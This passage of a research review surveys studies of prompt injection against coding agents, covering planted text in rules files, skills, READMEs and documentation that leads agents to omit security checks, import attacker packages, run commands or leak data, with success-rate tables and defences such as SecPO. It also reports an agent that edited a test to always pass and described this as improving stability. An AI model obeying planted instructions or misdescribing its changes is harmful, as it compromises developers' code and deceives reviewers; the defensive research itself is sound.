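Poor wording alone can have an effect of similar size. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 small Python tasks covering 33 weakness types, and worded each task in four ways. The versions range from one that reads like an expert's specification to one that reads like a beginner's request, with missing details and contradictions. None of the four versions mentions security or suggests an unsafe method. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, completed the tasks.

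The rate of access-control flaws rose from 13.6% with the clearest wording to 49.8% with the worst. Flaws in handling errors and other exceptional conditions rose from 23.1% to 58.6%, while injection flaws hardly changed, at 31.3% and 30.8%. Two sets of reworded prompts gave much the same pattern, so a few particular phrases are unlikely to explain it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the most direct way to write a database query is often unsafe, even when the request is clear. Access control, they suggest, has to cover every case, which is harder when the request is unclear. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

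The exact percentages should be read with some caution. The vulnerability rate includes only programs that did what the request asked, and fewer did so when the wording was poor, so the rates for the four levels are based on somewhat different sets of programs. The team repeated the assessment with a majority vote of three language models and saw the same trend, but two of the three, GPT-4o and Grok-3, were also among the models under test. According to a note in the paper, the agreement scores for its check of the prompt levels are placeholders, and the actual scores will be computed for the final version.

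Even so, if the prompts with planted text were also less clear than the ordinary ones, access-control flaws could rise by as much as 36 points without the assistant following the planted instructions. This probably didn't happen in the Flask experiment, where most of the weaknesses were injection flaws, which clarity barely affects. The difference in tasks is a bigger concern there. But experiments that measure missing permission checks need to keep the wording of the request fixed, because wording affects those flaws the most.

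### Instruction files that discourage checks

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tests current models with an instruction file written to make them leave out checks. It uses 36 tasks from real C and C++ projects, in which an agent fills in a missing piece of code. Most of the relevant checks stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use. No similar test appears to have been published for permission checks, or with the largest models now available.

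For each of 12 weakness classes, the team wrote two instruction files that presented defensive checks as poor engineering. One file was worded as a recommendation to leave the checks out, the other as a requirement. The team tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The developer's request was the same with and without the file. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash a flawed version no longer caused an error.

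The malicious files changed the share of secure completions by between −8 and +6 points, with increases in four of the six cases. Each task was compared with and without a file, and in 30 of the 204 pairs only one completion was secure. That completion was the one with the file in 15 pairs and the one without it in the other 15.

Each agent attempted each task only once in each condition, and a change of fewer than six tasks could be chance. For one agent with 36 tasks, an effect of up to about 17 points could therefore go undetected. Pooling all the pairs gives a tighter estimate, with a rough 95% interval for the average effect of about 5 points either way. The interval is somewhat wider after accounting for the fact that each run without a file appears in two pairs. These results rule out an average effect of 50 or 80 points on these tasks, but a harmful effect of a few points is still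 possible.

These results do not show that newer models have solved the problem, because the experiments differed. The file gave general advice alongside a specific task, whereas the Flask comment was the task. The languages and the methods of detecting flaws also differed. The files did have some influence in individual cases. On one task, Claude Code's final message said it had added no extra null or bounds checks because of the file's instructions, and the resulting code was insecure, while the version written without the file was secure.

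*AgentLens* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, lists two vulnerabilities from 2026 in which an attacker's coding standard led a coding agent to write unsafe SQL. These entries show that project guidance can weaken input handling in a real tool, but they don't include a success rate. Attacks succeed more often when the planted text asks for an addition. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered bug reports to request a dangerous helper function. On average, 51.7% of attempts produced a fix that contained the function and passed the project's tests.

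Current models leave out memory checks when similar code nearby lacks them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of identical tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure completions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure, and it fell for every agent, including those running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Telling the agents to follow the existing style strengthened the effect, and telling them to be careful about security weakened it but did not remove it.

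That study used no planted instruction, and the 35.4 points combine the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. On a separate set of 96 web-application tasks, insecure neighbouring programs lowered the share of correct and secure code by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours. Still, the result for the C and C++ projects shows that a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and still omit a check. It also makes it harder to attribute the small effect of the instruction files to current models always writing these checks. Models often omit them, but in the one direct test so far, written advice to do so made little measurable difference.

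## Experiments on steering the choice of software packages

Instead of getting an assistant to write flawed code, an attacker can get it to import a flawed package. A package is code that someone else wrote and published in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The PDF generator in the invoice page example would be a package.

### Why picking a package is a security decision

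As NVIDIA's test with Codex showed, a package's code can run during setup, before the application starts. Installing a package also brings in code from the packages it depends on. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding that installing the average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

Anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so attackers register misspellings of popular package names and wait for people to install them by mistake. In a 2016 experiment, also cited by Bagmar and Saraf, such packages drew 45,334 installations in two weeks.

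Language models are another source of wrong names, because they sometimes import a package that doesn't exist but whose name sounds right. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one, and the next developer whose assistant invents it may install the attacker's code. This attack works without a planted instruction, as long as the model invents the same name more than once. Bagmar and Saraf mention a catalogue of 205,000 predictably invented names that Spracklen and colleagues compiled.

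Models vary widely in how often they invent package names. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured this in five open models that had an ordinary, harmless skill in their context. Phi-4-mini, a small general-purpose model from Microsoft, invented package names at rates of 13–32%, depending on the set of requests. The rates were 0–4% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models built for programming. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven newer models a project that imported Celery but never named the package to install, and all seven found the right name in every run. This test was easy because Celery is popular and its package has the same name as its import.

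Unregistered names also turn up in real documentation. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a scan of 8,265 files that companies publish for AI agents to read. In 120 of them, the researchers found package or domain names that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company responded within an hour, and a few dozen other responses followed. The records showed that the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes were involved in the installations.

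The companies had written the files themselves, so nobody had planted those names. The scan gives no compliance rate, because the researchers couldn't count the agents that read a file and installed nothing. But it does show agents installing unfamiliar packages on corporate machines, outside the laboratory.

### A skill that recommends the attacker's package

An attacker who relies on invented names has to wait for the model to make a mistake. Liu and colleagues tested whether a modified skill could make a model use a name the attacker had picked. They call their measure the targeted hallucination rate:

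THR(*S*) = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ P(*a* ∈ Deps(M(*S*, *q*))), summed over all requests *q* in *Q*

Here M(*S*, *q*) is the model's response to a coding request *q* with the skill *S* in its context. Deps is the set of packages that the response imports, installs or lists as dependencies, and *a* is the attacker's package. In the main experiments each model answered each request once, so the rate is the share of responses in which the attacker's package appears.

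The experiments used four sets of harmless Python tasks. A language model wrote two of the sets, one based on the most popular packages of all time and the other on those of the past year. The other two came from Stack Overflow questions, divided the same way. In most tests, the attacker's package was `awesome_request`, a made-up alternative to the popular `requests` library.

Some of the modified skills contained a plain recommendation to use the package, and others text that an automated search had optimised for success. Each cell in the table gives the rate for the plain recommendation first, then the rate for the optimised text.

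| Model | Generated, all time | Generated, past year | Stack Overflow, all time | Stack Overflow, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% / 79% | 13% / 79% | 2% / 39% | 13% / 72% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% / 35% | 19% / 36% | 13% / 21% | 5% / 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67% / 90% | 56% / 88% | 27% / 32% | 15% / 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61% / 94% | 63% / 94% | 22% / 52% | 10% / 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88% / 100% | 81% / 97% | 28% / 62% | 17% / 64% |

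The plain recommendation worked in about 2% to 88% of responses and the optimised text in about 21% to 100%. The benign baseline for a made-up name should be close to zero, so the skill accounts for nearly all of these results. But the test sets appear to be small, so differences of a few points mean little. The largest Qwen model's 81.08% and 97.30%, for example, match 30 and 36 responses out of 37.

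Larger Qwen models were not safer. The 32-billion-parameter version had the highest rate in the family in all eight comparisons, though some margins were tiny. The Qwen models invented far fewer packages than Phi-4-mini but followed the plain recommendation more often in every set. A model that rarely invents packages can still be easy to steer towards an invented one, perhaps because the guidance in its context has more influence on its output.

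When the plain recommendation was for requets, a misspelling of requests, the 14B Qwen model never used it and the 32B model used it in 9% of responses. They used dhskhdjn, a meaningless string of letters, in 45% and 47% of responses respectively. The low rates for requets therefore seem to reflect spelling correction more than a judgement about whether the package is trustworthy. With the optimised text, the rates for requets rose to 74% and 100%.

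The main runs allowed the skill to name the package. When the researchers removed the name or shortened it to initials, the rate fell to 0%. A reviewer who reads the skill can therefore look up the name, although several scanners failed to flag these skills.

All five models were open, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. They generated text in response to a request and weren't running inside a product that might look up a package or ask for approval. The results show that a skill can steer a model's choice of package, but not how often this would happen in Claude Code or Codex.

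### ImportSnare: recommendations in retrieved documentation

An older experiment, with the planted text in programming documentation, did include closed models. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents for material related to a request and pass the best matches to the model. They added recommendations for the attacker's package to documents about popular libraries, along with text that raised those documents in the search ranking. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model's code imported the package, not if it only mentioned the package in a comment.

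The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the package names tested in each language.

| Closed model | Python (12 names) | Rust (5 names) | JavaScript (4 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0–27% | 6–29% | 0–5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12–68% | 10–63% | 5–10% |
| GPT-4o | 0–47% | 10–67% | 1–12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0–33% | 50–96% | 5–14% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which draw charts. Among the closed models, only GPT-4o mini passed 50% for either library. GPT-4 Turbo imported the fake matplotlib in 3% of cases. The paper's text also gives a success rate of 51% for DeepSeek-R1, an open model, but the highest rate in the results for that model is 47%.

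Ye, Su and Qian suggest that the JavaScript rates are low because the language has more flexible ways to import packages. A simpler explanation is that the models received less of the planted text. On average, two or three of the ten documents retrieved for each JavaScript request were the attacker's, compared with four to nine for Python and Rust. The low rates therefore don't show that models resist the attack better in JavaScript.

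Several of the names belonged to real packages already known to be malicious, and some of these had low success rates. A misspelling of "requests" never succeeded on three of the four closed models, and a malicious JavaScript name succeeded at most 14% of the time on any of them. Ye, Su and Qian point to the models' ability to correct typos, and suggest that models have also learned from their training data to avoid some known malware.

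The typo explanation fits Liu and colleagues' results, but the evidence for learned avoidance is weak. The malicious JavaScript name succeeded about as often as the invented JavaScript names. rsscraper, a known malicious Rust package, had the experiment's highest success rate, 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it probably helped that the attacker's documents filled more than nine of the ten places in that test. The closed models also imported malware_seaborn in 20–53% of cases, so even an explicit warning in the name often didn't prevent the import.

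Some of these figures are based on very few requests. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 requests, and the rates for the misspelled `requests` package are multiples of one eighth, which suggests eight. An observed rate of 0% in eight requests is compatible with a true rate well above 20%.

In a test with DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate began to rise once the planted documents made up only about 3% of those that mentioned matplotlib, or 0.01% of the database. Ye, Su and Qian acknowledge that real search systems cover far more material and often re-rank their results, which could weaken the attack. They also misled GitHub Copilot in a demonstration but did not measure how often this worked. The closed models in the main experiment are now several generations old.

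### Setup instructions in Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and Cursor

Bagmar and Saraf went further by letting current products carry out the installation. In June 2026 they tested nine combinations of product and model on twelve kinds of attack, each placed in a project's ordinary setup files. Every time, they asked the agent to set up a newly copied project and install its dependencies. They counted an attack as caught if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. A later warning counted as a miss, because the package's code could already have run.

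The agents caught obvious misspellings in 268 of 270 runs and refused the package in all 90 runs where only an error message suggested it. Results varied much more when the package had a plausible name or came from an untrusted registry, as this table of attacks caught shows.

| Product and model | Plausible name (of 30) | Mixed registry (of 10) | Local registry (of 10) | Web registry (of 10) | Hidden registry (of 10) | Build file (of 10) |
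|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
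| Cursor, automatic choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plausible name is a variant that could pass for the real one, for instance without its hyphen. A mixed registry supplies both a private package that the project needs and a fake version of a public one. The local and web registries both serve a malicious package, the local one from an address on the developer's machine and the web one from a disposable public address. In the last two columns, the registry's address is in the list of required packages or in a build file.

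Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught all 50 registry attacks. The three Codex models together caught 16 of 150, and Cursor, which chooses a model for each request, caught 2 of 50. With the local registry, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, opened it and found code that searched for passwords and keys. Most of the others followed the setup file.

Some of these misses are understandable, because companies often run their own registries and an agent usually has no list of the ones its user trusts. Bagmar and Saraf accept that an agent could reasonably assume that a local registry is a development copy. Missing the plausible names is harder to excuse, because a quick search of PyPI would turn up the real package.

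In 270 runs across ten packages, no agent refused to install a package version with known vulnerabilities. After installing the package, Opus named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. Agents in the other seven combinations of model and coding tool never mentioned it. An attacker who can edit the list of required packages may therefore not need a malicious package.

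The same model did better or worse depending on the product, so a model's result in one product may not hold in another. Opus caught the local registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in a longer test with Copilot. Sonnet caught the web registry in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but in all 10 in Copilot.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before running commands and the second to Copilot's security instructions. They didn't test either feature separately, and the products differ in other ways. The runs were also non-interactive, so nobody was there to use the pause.

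In the tests of wrong names, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 of 1,080 runs and then flagged the problem in 68 of those. But the names weren't registered, so the installation could not succeed, and the error may have alerted the agent. In a smaller test with Rust, Bagmar and Saraf found that Sonnet and GPT-5.5 corrected a misspelling only because the build failed. A registered package would not cause this error, so agents would probably give fewer warnings after trying to install it.

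Security prompts helped, but only with the problem they described. Across the three Codex models, a prompt to check package sources raised the share of hidden registries caught from 0% to 93%, in 15 runs at each level. It had no effect on how often the models caught vulnerable versions. A separate prompt about versions raised Sonnet's result on one vulnerable package from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

These agents were setting up existing projects, so the experiment doesn't measure which package they would choose while writing new code. None of the three studies measured how often a current commercial agent would pick a new package because a skill recommends it.

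### From an import line to harm

If nobody has registered the package named in an import line, the program fails with an error, which gives the developer a reason to look more closely. This doesn't protect the developer for long, because an attacker can plant the text first and register the package once models start to recommend it. Registries can also take a package down, as npm did with the one in Forever Security's report.

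A coding agent may then install the package itself, while a simpler assistant leaves that to the developer. Ye, Su and Qian assume that developers will copy the code, see an error about a missing module and install whatever it names. That is plausible for a hurried beginner, but the researchers didn't test it with people.

A lockfile may also block a malicious package. It records the exact package versions a project uses, usually with a checksum for each, and a build that installs strictly from the lockfile won't fetch anything else. But adding a package normally updates the lockfile, so the new entry can arrive in the same pull request as the import. If a reviewer approves the pull request, the checksum only ensures that everyone gets the same malicious package. A company registry that serves only approved packages is a stronger barrier, as long as the agent can't install from anywhere else.

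Checks can also run just before installation. Bagmar and Saraf built one for Claude Code that examines a package's name, source and version and blocks suspicious commands. It caught 10 of 11 attacks, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed, though they had designed it for those same attacks. It missed the package suggested by an error message, which exists on PyPI and looks normal to an automated check, but every agent had refused that package. The check also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages.

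## Tests of complete coding agents

Most tests of complete coding agents count how often the agent runs an unwanted command or leaks data, and very few count how often it writes flawed code. The results are still relevant, because both kinds of attack depend on the agent reading the planted text and acting on it. An agent that runs a planted command would probably also add a script or a package if instructed to.

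The later steps differ. A harness can ask for approval before the agent runs a command, and a sandbox can block the network connection that a leak needs. Neither measure does much to stop flawed code, because the developer asked the agent to edit files and expects to use the result. In the experiments on insecure code, planted text also had more effect when it asked for an addition than when it discouraged checks, so the rates below are a better guide to added scripts and packages than to missing checks.

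### AIShellJack: commands in rules files

The first large test dates from September 2025. For *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built AIShellJack, a program that opens a coding editor, gives it a task and records the commands the editor runs. The products they tested have changed a great deal since.

The researchers wrote 314 payloads from a public library of commands that security teams use to test detection tools. The payloads covered 70 known attack techniques, from listing files to stealing passwords. The researchers placed each payload among ordinary coding advice in a rules file. They used five rules files, each paired with a real open-source project of a different kind, such as a C++ program or a browser extension. In every test, they asked the assistant to refactor the project according to the rules. They turned approval prompts off and ran each test once, for up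 to three minutes.

In Cursor's automatic mode, which picks the model itself, the attacks succeeded in 66.9–84.1% of tests, depending on the project. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that at least partly matched the planted one. This standard is loose, but it doesn't seem to have inflated the rates much. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic scoring was correct for 99.1% of them, and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the entire payload.

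The success rates depend heavily on how the researchers worded the planted text. In a follow-up with 20 payloads, changing the developer's request made little difference, and between 15 and 19 payloads succeeded each time. When the text around the payload changed, successes ranged from 0 to 19. The 84% rate therefore applies to one template, and an attacker who worded the text less effectively might have almost always failed against the same editor.

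In a side test closer to flawed code, the researchers changed the planted text so that the agent would write the commands into a source file. The code contained them in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). Restricting the agent's terminal access would not stop these commands, because they run when the developer runs the program. The added code was crude, and anyone who opened the file would have seen system commands unrelated to the refactoring. Still, the result suggests that an agent that runs planted commands is about as likely to write them into the project.

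None of the later studies described here repeats the AIShellJack tests on current versions of the two editors. Researchers have tested other products and other places to plant text. The closest recent figure for instruction files is Forever Security's success rate of more than 90% on Codex, which comes from a single planted file.

### One model, two editors

Liu and colleagues also ran two models in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot, on the same TypeScript project. Claude Sonnet 4 complied in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 73.9% of tests in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. (The paper's text gives 76.8% for Gemini in Cursor, but 73.9% fits the paper's breakdown of outcomes.) Gemini therefore complied more often than Claude in Cursor but less often in Copilot.

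As in the package tests, the same model can refuse a planted instruction in one product and follow it in another.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the harness caused the difference. The rules files came from a collection written for Cursor, so Copilot may have given them less weight. In Copilot, Gemini ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of tests, which could mean it overlooked the planted text rather than recognised it as an attack.

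### Instructions in README files

A README file explains how to install and use a project, so an agent that sets up the project has good reason to follow it. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files from open-source projects in five programming languages and planted instructions among the setup steps, meant to make the agent send a private file to someone else.

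The main agent tested could operate a whole computer and ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. An attempt counted as successful only if the private data arrived at an outside server, and the success rate still reached about 85%.

Direct commands worked best, succeeding in about 84% of tests, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. When the planted text was only a suggestion, the agent refused more often and, according to its logs, tended to skip the step as optional. Appeals to teamwork or company policy fell in between. This pattern may not hold when the instructions call for flawed code, because neither wording had much effect in Santos de Moura and colleagues' test.

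Agents also follow links in a README. According to Help Net Security, instructions two links away from the main file succeeded about 91% of the time, so checking only the README is not enough. Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow at most one level of links, but their own results barely support this. In a smaller test of seven actions, with seven attempts at each setting, instructions one link away worked at least as often as those in the README itself.

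The requested action mattered more. With the instruction in the README, uploading the private file worked in six of seven attempts and emailing it in one. Kao and colleagues suggest that safety training has made models wary of email but not of equivalent file operations. If that is right, models might follow a request for a weak hash function or an extra package more readily than a request to leak data, because the first looks like normal programming.

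None of the three other agents tested sent the data. One of them, OpenDevin, complied by finding the file and issuing the command to copy it to the attacker's server, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The sandbox would not have stopped the agent from writing an insecure function into the project.

In a separate simulation, four models complied in 46–79% of tests, with 150 tests per model. An attack counted as successful as soon as the agent called a function that would have leaked data, so these rates aren't comparable with the 85%.

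### Malicious skill files

Skills, like instruction files, are meant to be followed. In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of product and model on coding and data-processing tasks. The harms included leaked data, altered results, weakened file permissions and deleted files. For each attack, a small program checked whether the harm had occurred.

The table shows results for attacks that take effect in a single session. The fourth column covers only the runs in which the agent opened or ran the poisoned file.

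| Product | Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded once the agent used the file | Agent explicitly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 25.3% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 27B | 53.9% | 68.4% | 5.8% |
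| OpenCode | GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 62.9% | 3.2% |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash almost never refused, and when attacks on it failed, it was often only because it didn't use the poisoned file. An agent that became better at finding and using skills could therefore become easier to attack. Opus 4.7 resisted most, but it completed only 47.6% of the users' tasks with poisoned skills, compared with 61.4% with clean ones, probably because it sometimes rejected the useful parts of a skill along with the harmful ones.

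In a second set of attacks, the first session changed the skill, and the harm occurred when a later session reused it. These attacks succeeded in 9.4–69.3% of cases. Refusals became rarer, falling from 25.3% to 2.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

These rates overstate how often an average malicious skill would work, because Ning and colleagues discarded 30% of their candidate attacks after trial runs, often because the cover story was weak. Some of the attacks also used altered scripts, which succeeded more often than altered documents because agents usually ran the scripts without reading them. An agent that runs a malicious script is executing the attacker's code rather than following a planted instruction.

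Altering the user's results is the harm most like writing flawed code. Ning and colleagues group it with data theft and data poisoning, and nearly all agents resisted this group of attacks better than any other. But data theft had consistently low success rates, which pulled the group's average down, so the average does not reliably indicate how often agents altered results.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, report higher attack success rates from a simpler test. They hid 471 commands in 2,826 skill files, using six language models to write harmless-sounding descriptions, and asked two agents to build a small web app. Over 5,629 runs, the attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time against Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash and 71.6–74.0% of the time against Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The agents refused because they recognised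 a danger in only 1.99% of runs.

Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI succeeded about 96% of the time in one study and 64% in the other. Differences between the tests could easily explain this gap. Yang and colleagues told the agent to review the available skills, which made it likely to read the planted text. They also counted an attack as successful even if the agent only said that it would run the command. The rate for Qwen Code is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because the three language models that judged the runs agreed about Qwen no more often than expected by chance.

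As with the README files, compliance varied with the type of harm, at least for one agent. Qwen Code complied with 38.5% of the commands meant to send data out, far below its overall rate, while Gemini CLI complied with 95.5%.

Malicious skills already circulate, but the known ones mostly attack the developer's machine. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 from public registries and sharing sites. Of these, 86.3% presented a trusted-looking program as a requirement and contained instructions for the agent to install it. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so it reflects one campaign more than attackers in general.

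Guo and colleagues also generated malicious skills and ran them in a real coding agent. The intended harm occurred for 94.5% of the skills with malicious code and 75.8% of those with malicious instructions. The system that generated the skills used each failure to improve later attempts, so these aren't compliance rates. Still, the gap suggests that planted instructions are less reliable than planted code.

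Some test skills do target the code an agent writes. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, describes payloads that make an agent add code to the user's program that contacts an attacker's server. None of the skill-file rates above is for this kind of attack alone.

### SecPO: training a model to ignore planted text

A harness can limit what an agent does, but developers can also train the model to resist planted instructions. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such method. The researchers plant an unrelated instruction in the data that accompanies an ordinary request. A second language model rewrites the instruction up to 240 times to find a version that works on the model being trained. The training then rewards the model for answering the user and penalises it for answering the attacker.

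The researchers measure progress with this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₁ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the clean input and *x*′ is the same input with planted text. The answer to the user is *y*₁ and the answer to the attacker is *y*₂. The model in training gives these answers with probability π, and the original model with probability π₀. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model in training becomes more likely to give *y*₁ relative to *y*₂.

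An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, uses the same formula but with *x*′ everywhere. This keeps the new model close to the original's behaviour under attack, which the training is meant to remove. SecPO compares the new model with the original's behaviour on clean input, so the new model can change its response to attacks and stay equally useful otherwise.

The researchers tested the method against three kinds of attack that adapt to the model and that they hadn't used in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 89.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 10.5% with the method. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was 92.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.2% with the method. These rates are per target, and the attacker had up to 800 attempts at each target in two of the tests and ten in the third. The models did about as well as before on ordinary tasks.

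The improvement also appeared in tests of agents. On 1,838 agent tasks with fixed attacks, the attacks succeeded 50.8% of the time against the original Qwen model, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. SecPO's rate was higher, at 12.3%, on the 481 tasks where the planted instruction was close in subject to the user's request. A planted instruction to weaken the code the developer asked for would probably belong in this group.

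A more serious limit for coding assistants is that SecPO relies on the harness to label each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted part. A harness can label a README or a web page as untrusted, but an instruction file or a skill is useful only if the model follows it. If an attacker adds a paragraph to a project's AGENTS.md and the harness treats the file as trusted, SecPO doesn't train the model to ignore that paragraph.

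### Attacks that leave the task done

In the agent tests, 140 attacks still succeeded against the Qwen model trained with SecPO. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task. One of these produced flawed code. The user had asked the agent to repair a Python environment, and the project's README contained an unrelated instruction to write a helper function using MD5, a hash function that is no longer secure. The agent repaired the environment, then wrote the function and ran it.

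A user who asks for a repair will usually check whether it worked. If it did, they have little reason to read the rest of the change, but if it failed, they will go back to the agent's output and may find the planted code there. In NVIDIA's test, the missing greeting would have given the developer a reason to look.

Neither SecPO nor SkillHarm tested whether users noticed anything, so the inspection rates in this example are invented. If users checked every failed task but only one in five completed ones, and always found the problem when they checked, they would catch all 65 attacks that left the task undone. They would catch only 15 of the 75 attacks in completed tasks and miss the other 60.

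In the single-session tests by Ning and colleagues, the agent also completed the user's task in 48.1% of successful skill attacks, averaged over six agents. With clean skills, the same agents completed about 49% of their tasks on average, so task failure was a poor warning sign of an attack.

Chen and colleagues found that the planted text in the remaining successful attacks often presented the unwanted action as a step the task required. An agent that believes this sees no conflict to report, and a developer who sees the extra file may assume the repair needed it.

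### The studies compared

The rates in this table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the products. The years are when the models came out.

| Study | Published | What was planted | What counted as success | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | September 2025 | Commands in rules files | Agent ran at least part of the command | Cursor's automatic choice (2025) | 66.9–84.1% |
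| Liu and colleagues, two editors | September 2025 | Commands in a rules file | Same | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 41.1–73.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, side test | September 2025 | Request to put commands in source code | Code contained the commands | Model not specified | 88.2% |
| Kao and colleagues | March 2026 | Data-leaking steps in README files | Private data reached an outside server | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | Up to about 85% |
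| Kao and colleagues, simulation | March 2026 | Same | Agent called a function that would leak data | Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 46–79% |
| Ning and colleagues, single session | June 2026 | Harmful instructions or scripts in skills | A program confirmed the harm | Eight model and product pairs (2025–2026) | 27.4–86.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Commands in skill files | Agent ran the command or said it would | Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Plus (2025) | 95.5–96.1%, 71.6–74.0% |
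| Chen and colleagues, agent tasks | October 2026 | Instructions in untrusted text, such as READMEs and tool output | Agent achieved the attacker's goal | Qwen3.6-27B (2026), before and after SecPO | 50.8%, then 7.6% |

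## Whether the assistant tells the user what it added

A coding agent's description of its finished work may be the only warning anyone gets that it made an extra change. Many researchers have measured how often agents follow planted instructions, but very few have measured how often agents mention doing so.

### Who reads what

An assistant can mention a change in four places, each with its own readers.

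| Place | Main readers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | The developer who made the request | Usually stays outside the project |
| Code comment | Anyone who opens the file or the diff, including AI tools | Until someone deletes it |
| Commit message | Reviewers, and maintainers who search the history later | As long as the project's history |
| Pull request description | The reviewer, often before the diff | As long as the pull request's record |

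A warning in one place may not reach the person who needs it. Suppose the agent building the invoice page mentions in the chat that it left out the ownership check, but the developer skims past the warning, and the colleague who reviews the pull request never sees the chat. Researchers who scored only chat replies would still count this as disclosure.

Maintainers of open-source projects often can't see the chat because it belongs to a stranger, so they depend on the other three places. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, says that reviewers' time is scarce and that it helps to know which parts of a contribution came from a tool.

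What the assistant writes in these places also varies. The most useful message names the change and its source. Claude Code did this once in Santos de Moura and colleagues' test, attributing the missing memory checks to the instruction file in its final message.

An assistant can also report the change but describe it as routine work. In an example from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent read planted text in a project's documentation and edited a test so that it would always pass. The agent told the user that the edit would make the tests more stable, which gave the user a reason to accept it.

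The assistant may also say nothing about what it added. A reviewer who spots the unexplained change in the diff might at least ask why it is there. A false explanation could be more harmful than silence because it gives the reviewer an answer before they ask, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Silence with and without an order

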